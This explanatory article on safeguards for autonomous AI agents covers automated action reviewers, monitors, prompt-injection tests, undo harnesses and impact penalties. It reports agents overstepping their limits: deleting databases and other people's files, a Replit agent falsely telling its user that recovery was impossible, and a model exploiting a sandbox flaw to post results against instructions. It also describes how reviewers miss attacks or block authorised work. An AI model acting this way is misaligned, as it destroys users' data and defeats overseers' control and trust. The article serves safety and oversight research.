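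The reviewer works in two stages. First, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the model rereads the same text, reasons step by step, and gives a final answer.

This takes little compute because most actions need only one word of output. But the second stage can only overturn blocks, so it never reviews a dangerous action that the first stage allowed. It also sometimes releases a dangerous action that the first stage rightly stopped.

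Both stages use the same instructions. The reviewer must judge what a command would really do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer must consider the script's contents. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as irreversible deletions, sending data outside the company, and switching off logging. The reviewer must also interpret permission narrowly. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not permission to act. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job might be a colleague's.

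### What the reviewer doesn't receive

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools.

If the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved something similar. Withholding tool output also prevents an attacker's text on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. If a hidden instruction makes the agent post the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can block the post without seeing the instruction, because the user never asked for the passwords to be posted.

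The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool output, so it can't check where a detail came from. When an agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. But when Anthropic tested adding the explanations and tool output, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages too gave the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

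The agent still reads the tool output, so a separate program scans that output for hidden instructions and attaches a warning if it finds any. A similar problem arises when one agent delegates to another, because the second agent receives its task as if from a user, and everything in the task looks authorised. The reviewer checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's whole record when the results come back. If it finds a problem in that record, it only adds a warning to the results.

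### What happens after a block

When an action is denied, the agent is also told to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops and brings in the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry, and a job can continue overnight. But an agent that keeps trying gives the reviewer more opportunities to make a mistake. If the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and each decision were independent, at least one of three dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, and the agent usually switches to something safer, so 43% is closer to a worst case.

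### The first error rates

Anthropic measured false positives on its employees' ordinary tool calls and false negatives on two sets of dangerous ones.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses on real overeager actions. The set of real overeager actions has only 52 cases, because a case is included only if the agent tried something dangerous in a real session and somebody noticed. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses, and with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody spotted, and those may be harder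 for a model to spot too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history, and the reviewer allowed it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version that helped more than it hurt.

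What these rates mean in practice depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous:

- Harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40
- Dangerous actions let through: 10 × 17% ≈ 2

The reviewer blocks about 48 actions, of which only 8 are dangerous. With the first stage alone, it would block about 850 harmless actions and let through fewer than one dangerous action on average. The second stage prevents roughly 800 retries but lets through about one more dangerous action. Avoiding those retries is worth losing a test file, but not the company's database. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, about 17 would get through, while the number of false alarms would hardly change.

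The same arithmetic undermines one of Anthropic's later arguments. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of a denial even if every action is harmless. Only an examination of the blocked actions could show whether they were dangerous or the denials were false alarms.

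### The August tests

When it announced that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic published further results alongside the experiment with 1,053 testers.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by supplying more context about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement carried over to new attacks. Over both sets of attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed its attacks to find failures, so neither the 12% nor the 7% estimates the miss rate in ordinary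 use.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with every permission check turned off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the reviewer had almost nothing to catch, and the test provides little evidence of how well it works.

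The test is more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. Some of that reduction may come from Codex's sandbox, which full access also turns off. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

The last comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

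These are percentages of flagged sessions. Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flags all the harmful sessions, but flags 1,000 sessions in total under manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The two modes would be equally dangerous, and auto mode's rate would be lower only because it triggered more false flags.

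Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in experience and in the work they gave the agent. The comparison could even be biased in favour of manual approval, since auto mode is meant for long sessions, which give an agent more chances to do harm. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to assign the mode at random and count the harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

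### OpenAI's version

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only actions that would leave it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

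The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real cases.

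This design relies heavily on the sandbox, but the reviewer doesn't see what happens inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the feature doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model strategically hiding its intentions.

### When the user hasn't said what is off limits

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on vague requests. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the user hadn't fully specified what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Even among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately made the tasks ambiguous.

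Yang, Zhou and colleagues investigated the cause in November (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on another coding agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The request doesn't mention ownership, but the benchmark's answer permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files as well, and the reviewer approved the deletion.

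Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule found in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues added to each request one sentence stating the limits, such as "only files in the development area that belong to alex", and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | The same, with limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | The same, with limits stated |
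|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which is unusual and suggests that the reviewers had mostly been guessing what the user wanted. Auto mode's instructions treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden, so even without a specific rule against these actions, a reviewer that followed the instructions strictly would have blocked them, along with many that the user did want.

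The samples are small, especially for Claude Code, whose agent took only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its reviewer was also inconsistent when it judged those 24 actions three times under the original requests, missing 13, then 10, then 16. A company that tests a reviewer once could easily mistake this variation for an improvement or a decline.

Using a stronger model for the review didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

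Yang and colleagues also used a common test procedure to compare reviewers that received tool output with reviewers that didn't. Even with the limits stated, reviewers without the output approved 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. Reviewers with the output approved 4%. However, Yang and colleagues didn't plant hostile text in the output, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic should include it. A safer compromise might be for ordinary software to look up the job's owner and pass only that fact to the reviewer.

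An automated reviewer may also approve an action despite a stated limit. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions even though it had rated their authorisation as low, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. If a company wants its limits to be firm, low authorisation should be enough to block an action, however harmless it looks.

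Stating the limits in the request, before any review, brought the largest benefit. When the agents repeated all the tasks this way, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) removed the statement of what the user consented to from otherwise identical tasks, and Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits they added to the requests from the benchmark's answers, which made them always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, so a company would do better to keep the permanent ones in a standing policy.

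### Reviewing the whole run

A series of reasonable actions can still cause harm. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a project folder to test a report, then publish the folder an hour later so that a contractor can see the code. Each step is routine, but together they make the customer list public. To account for this, *DreamGuard* (2026) presents a checking system for agents that scores the immediate danger of an action separately from the risk built up over the run, and can put an action on hold for either reason.

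Auto mode's reviewer receives the earlier tool calls as context, but it only decides whether the next action may run. *AgentDoG2* (2026) distinguishes this kind of check, made before each step, from an audit of a completed run. Checking before a step can prevent harm, but it happens before the action's outcome is known, while an audit can draw on the full record after the harm may already have happened.

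The length of the record also makes it hard to review. According to *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for compressing such records, the evidence of harm may be sparse, delayed or buried in harmless material, so the main difficulty is retaining and combining scattered clues. In the example above, the reviewer would have to connect two actions that might be 300 tool calls apart.

OpenAI built an automated monitor after it had to pause internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that checks on single actions no longer showed where a whole run was heading. Capable models can also find gaps in a reviewer's checks. The monitor follows the run and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit the user set. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can check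 the record and resume the work if it was a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. One of the misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. An assessment of the monitor should count the harm such a command would have done if it had run, since a similar command may not time out.

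By October, OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in several layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This arrangement makes sense if the early layers use few enough resources to run on everything, because the more resource-intensive layers then need to examine only what the early ones flag.

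### Why one reviewer isn't enough

Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes that auto mode has solved prompt injection, and he would rather keep dangerous tools and data away from agents altogether. The reviewer is a language model, so it catches each attack only with some probability, and an attacker needs to find just one that it misses.

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on the reviewer alone. In its documentation for *Auto-review*, OpenAI tells companies to use it alongside good sandbox design, monitoring and their own policies. When GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files in July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, said this had mostly happened when both the sandbox and the automated review were turned off. Either might have stopped the deletions.

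If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and a sandbox fails to contain 10% of them, only 1.7% do harm, provided the two fail independently. But an agent and a reviewer that are both language models may make the same mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' study, the same Qwen model ran the agent and reviewed its actions, so a request that misled one could well have misled the other. A reviewing model also can't make up for information that it and the agent both lack, such as who owns a file.

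Willison's proposal is therefore compatible with the layered defence. The layers he prefers, such as a database account that can't delete records, are the ones most likely to fail independently of the reviewer. The reviewer is most useful for actions that the account has to permit, such as paying a new supplier. Software can enforce a maximum payment, but it can't check whether anyone meant to hire the supplier.

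## How can mistakes be made reversible?

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a customer who was using it to build an application. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. But the freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still access the live database. Lemkin complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

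The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin found that the rollback worked. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. After a failure, people should therefore try the recovery themselves rather than rely on the agent's account of the damage.

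Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the live database directly. The agent's changes can still reach it when the user publishes an app, because publishing also applies any columns or tables that the agent added or deleted in the development copy. If that destroys data, the user can restore the live database to an earlier moment. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the user can go back up to 7 days on one plan and 28 days on two others.

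The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records a similar loss on 24 April 2026, when a Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database, that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the whole storage volume. PocketOS's founder writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. It also kept the backups in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them too.

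PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Another customer asked for the same help after accidentally deleting a group of tables inside a running database. Railway replied in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the cases were very different, because it keeps a snapshot when someone deletes a volume. Whether a company can recover its data may therefore depend on which command deleted it.

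### Checking after the action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, proposed letting an agent act first and having a person judge the result. They argue that people often find a result easier to judge than the code that would produce it, much as tasting a cake reveals more than reading the recipe. (They accept that for an audit report, checking the process may be better.)

Acting without prior approval is risky, so GoEx undoes actions where it can and limits the possible damage in advance where it can't. For example, it can copy an email before deleting it so that the deletion can be reversed. It can't recall a sent email, so a user who finds that risk unacceptable can let the agent read mail but not send it. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still deny the agent access to a bank account.

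GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. In the first, the database holds the change as provisional until a person confirms or cancels it. Cancelling always restores the earlier state, but holding the change open slows the system and can make other users wait. In the second, a language model writes an operation meant to reverse the change, and GoEx tests the change and its reversal on a small mock database. Other users can keep working, but the reversal may be incomplete, and the model also writes the mock database used for the test.

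Checking afterwards helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability p, an unrepaired mistake costs L, and restoring the earlier state costs R. If people notice a fraction d of mistakes in time, the expected loss is

p × (d × R + (1 − d) × L).

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and undoing the mistake costs $200. Noticing and undoing 90% of mistakes would reduce the expected loss from $50 to $6.80. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of hidden defects, and at that rate the expected loss would be about $31. That is still less than the roughly $43 expected loss with approval by a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes. The comparison is only illustrative because it leaves out the cost of checking, and undo saves nothing when it costs as much as the mistake.

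### Five classes of action

Reversibility has already come up as a reason to give a task more freedom, but a button marked "undo" doesn't make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is acting, here the agent, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
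- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A private draft with a full version history meets all three conditions. If the agent shares the draft with a client and the client reads it, the history still holds the old text, but the draft no longer meets the third condition. Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define the second of five classes.

| Class | What recovery requires | Everyday example | Suggested policy |
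|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Reading a calendar | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private draft with a version history | Act, then notify the user |
| R2: compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leaves things acceptably close to before | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
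| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a shared folder | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing one customer's details to another | Never act alone |

The classes measure only recovery, so an action that can be undone may still do harm. A refundable booking for the wrong night, for instance, can leave a traveller without a room. A tool's name may also not be enough to determine its class. For example, when Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain box, but Safari didn't. All three browsers lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting. If the page saved every change, all three recovered the text.

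Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore uses the details of a call as well as the tool, and assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. A company can move a file edit to R1 by saving the old version first, but if the save fails, the edit returns to its original class. A saved copy never lowers the class of a disclosure.

### What the ratings show

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They placed 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, more than half are in R4. That share is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, because Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, however rarely agents use it.

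The protocol already lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their classes, and the result differed from their own rating for 118 of 481 tools. Under the labels, 20 tools would have run without an approval that the ratings required, and 41 would have needed an approval that the ratings didn't require. The labels can't express R2 because they don't record whether an action has a remedy or what it costs.

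A call's class can also depend on what happened earlier in a run. For example, an agent that has read a secret could leak it by fetching a web page. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" reclassifies as R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The researchers applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The attacker had succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have requested approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, to request approval before any action that writes data, would have covered 18 of them. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more requests than under the simpler rule.

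All 11 extra actions came from AgentDojo's messaging tasks, and all depend on treating a web fetch as a leak risk. When Waghmare and Sufi classified fetches as ordinary reading, the guard's result fell to 18. Treating fetches as a leak risk is reasonable, but the test supports that choice more than it supports the five classes. The test also shows only where the guard would have requested approval, and a person might still have approved the attack.

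The guard wouldn't spare people many interruptions either. It would have requested approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded would have finished without a request. A company that wants agents to work unattended would need to make more actions restorable, because classifying actions doesn't reduce the number that need approval.

The ratings are uncertain. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of them with an AI system's help and rated 148. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the original, and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The disagreement was worst in R1, the only class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi kept 1 of its 31 tools in that class and moved the rest to higher ones. Some of the disagreement is about whether to count side effects such as automatic notifications, which may reach outsiders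 before anyone reverses the change. Sufi approved most of the AI system's suggestions in batches, so the review doesn't establish which ratings are right. Until someone settles the R1 ratings, a company shouldn't use them as permission to skip approval.

### Three ways to prepare for an undo

Suppose an invoice agent has to change 200 suppliers' payment terms from 30 days to 60, then email each supplier about the change. The company keeps its supplier records in a small database stored as a single file.

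The simplest preparation is to save the earlier state:

1. The harness copies each supplier's current terms.
2. The agent changes them to 60 days.
3. If someone rejects the change, the harness restores the old terms, but only in records that still show 60 days.

The condition in step 3 protects other people's work. If an employee has since agreed 45 days with one supplier, the harness doesn't change that record. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of conditional restore on a small database, and it reversed the agent's change without overwriting a later one. The database's own rollback command couldn't undo the change, because the agent's tool had made it permanent before returning.

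*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that saves a file's old contents before every write. The agent can read files, edit them and make local commits without asking, because the harness can restore the files. A second model reviews shell commands, and a person decides only if the agent and that model still disagree. The agent can also upload code or fetch web pages without review if a person has approved the destinations in advance. The harness can't undo either action, so the advance approval only limits the damage, as in the kind of limit GoEx proposed. Eisenach and colleagues concede that approving a destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

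Saved records can't bring back 200 emails. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, address this by delaying everything that would leave the system. In Cordon, the supplier change would work like this:

1. The agent edits a private copy of the database. It can read the new terms there, while everyone else still sees the old ones.
2. The emails go into an outbox, and Cordon doesn't send them yet.
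3. Cordon checks the edits and emails together, using a record of the data behind each one.
4. If the whole job passes, Cordon updates the real database and releases the emails. Otherwise it discards both.

Step 3, like a review of the whole run, can catch a harmful combination of routine actions. For example, an agent might summarise a log that contains a secret key and try to post the summary to the team's chat. Cordon has recorded that the summary came from the log, so it can block the message before anyone receives it.

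Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky jobs. An agent without protection broke the policy in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they caused harm. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before harm and caught another 5 only afterwards. The researchers built the jobs around the kinds of harm that Cordon tracks, so the result probably overstates how well it would work on other jobs. When a person approved every flagged job, the average job took 31 seconds instead of 26.

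Cordon also undid agents' mistakes more completely than Git did. In all 15 trials where an agent made unwanted changes to a project folder, Cordon restored the folder well enough for work to resume. Git's ordinary restore command never did, because it left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. With a clean-up command added, Git succeeded in 12 trials. The remaining three failures involved file permissions, which Git didn't restore.

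Cordon can delay a change only if it can make the change in a private copy first. That is easy for a file, but a large database or cluster that is serving customers may be impossible to copy. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore let changes take effect at once and write every tool in three parts. For a tool that deletes a database, these are:

1. *Prepare* saves the database's structure and all its rows.
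2. *Exec* deletes the database.
3. *Reverse* is a script that can rebuild the database from the saved copy.

The tool has to save the copy before the deletion. For the supplier change, *prepare* would save the 200 old terms and *reverse* would restore them. CoAgent, which was designed for several agents sharing one system in a fixed order of priority, marks emails and payments as unrecoverable. It holds these actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished, because their work might still change what the message should contain.

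In a trial on 71 cluster-management tasks, a tool-building agent created 12 tools that could change the cluster, and all 12 had a working *reverse*. This is encouraging, but the trial covered only one kind of system. A working *reverse* may still leave some harm. If an agent shuts down a shop's payment service for ten minutes, *reverse* can restart the service but can't recover the lost sales. CoAgent also deletes its saved copies when a session's work becomes final, so someone who discovers a mistake the next day needs an ordinary backup.

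### What an undo can't restore

Restoring a backup can't make information private again once outsiders have read it. Deleting a message removes one copy, but the recipient may remember it or have forwarded it. A payment is also hard to reverse once someone has acted on it. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, a refund depends on the supplier's cooperation, and the supplier may already have spent the money or shipped goods. Physical harm is even harder to reverse, because restoring a driverless car's software after a collision doesn't heal anyone it injured.

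Restoring a file to an earlier version can destroy other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had another writer change a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the original with both edits removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the other writer had edited the same line, this method made no change and left the decision to a person.

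Undoing an agent's action can also remove other people's later work, and the damage can be hard to see. In one test, the agent created a database table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed. In another test, a colleague saved a commit after the agent's, and a standard Git command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. A good recovery test therefore has to check that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. Waghmare and Sufi made these changes one at a time, so they didn't test what happens if someone is still typing during the restore.

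The agent's own memory may need repair too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it. Suppose the invoice agent changed the suppliers' terms because it had stored a false note that company policy was now 60 days. Restoring the database would correct the 200 records, but the agent could make the same change next month unless someone also removes the note.

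## Can the system itself be designed to hold back?

Permissions, reviewers and backups work from outside the agent, and each leaves gaps. An agent that tends to choose modest actions would run into those gaps less often. Researchers have tried to build that tendency into the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and language model companies try to train it into their models.

### Why pursuing a goal causes side effects

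An objective covers only what its designer thought to include. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a robot earns points for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Going round the vase takes longer and breaking it loses no points, so the highest-scoring route goes through the vase. A designer could add a rule about vases, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that ruling out disruptions one by one takes a lot of human work and is unlikely to scale to complex environments.

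A better search can make the problem worse, because the more options an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that scores slightly higher on the objective but seriously harms something the objective omits.

Persistence has a similar effect. OpenAI had its long-running model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

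### Subtracting a penalty for impact

One remedy is to charge the agent for changing things, without listing which things matter. At each step, the agent's score becomes

reward − β × d(new state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that movement costs. Krakovna and colleagues want a penalty that saves the vase but still lets a robot break eggs for an omelette. Suppose breaking either one counts as an impact of 0.1, the route through the vase saves one point's worth of time, and the omelette is worth 50 points. If β is 100, each breakage costs 10 points, so the robot goes round the vase and makes the omelette. If β is 5, it breaks the vase. If β is 1,000, it never cooks.

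Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by "relative reachability", which is how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't.

They tested this in grid worlds, simulated boards on which a program learns by trial and error. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Suppose the board has 100 states, and pushing the box into the corner puts 60 out of reach while pushing it to the right puts 10 out of reach. The impacts are then 0.6 and 0.1. If β is 30 and the penalty applies once, the agent loses 18 points for the corner and 3 for the safer push, a difference that easily justifies a few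 extra moves.

The agent learned the safer route with this penalty and pushed the box into the corner without it. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed because it gave the maximum penalty to the push on either route. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, consider other goals instead of other states. Their penalty is based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

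d = average over goals g of |V_g(baseline) − V_g(current)|,

where V_g is the most reward the agent could collect if it switched to goal g. Breaking the vase lowers that figure for any goal that needs an intact vase. The designer doesn't have to choose the goals well. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated goals produced cautious and effective behaviour. The explanation is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will often keep its ability to pursue the one its designer should have specified.

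This penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent would also be penalized for acquiring administrative access it doesn't need. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change didn't. But penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

### Impact compared with what?

One obvious baseline is the starting state, but it penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents with either of the two penalties took the plate off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten the sushi, which is irreversible. An office agent with the same baseline might try to stop colleagues from editing their own files.

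A second option is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With some versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so leaving it whole counted as impact.

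Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This avoided both problems, but it requires forecasting later effects, since a vase that the agent has just put on a belt has not broken yet. Doing nothing can also be disastrous. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, and compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car would bring an agent no penalty. For an invoice agent, doing nothing leaves suppliers unpaid, and someone has to decide whether that is a sensible baseline.

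### Measuring impact outside a grid world

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. An office agent has no such simulator and too many states to compare. A database of 200 suppliers, each with one of two payment terms, has more than 10^60 possible states.

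The states also don't matter equally. An unweighted average gives the loss of a temporary file the same weight as the loss of a medical record, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. A penalty on changes in the agent's abilities might also miss some serious harms. An email that leaks a customer's details hardly changes what the agent can do next, so the penalty could be close to zero.

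Choosing β is also difficult. In the grid worlds, the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A company that had such a measure could use it as the objective instead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a partial solution. It extends Turner and colleagues' penalty to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method is related to the conformal prediction in KnowNo, and its guarantee also holds only on average.

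### Choosing from what a trusted source would do

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) takes a different approach, which needs no measure of impact. A quantilizer doesn't look for the single best action. For an invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The designer picks a source of actions that people already trust, such as what the company's accountants do with similar invoices.
2. The system ranks those actions by how well they serve the goal.
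3. It keeps the best fraction q, counting each action by how often the accountants take it.
4. It picks at random from that fraction, in proportion to how often the accountants take each action.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the accountants. If harm is always zero or more, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the source's expected harm.

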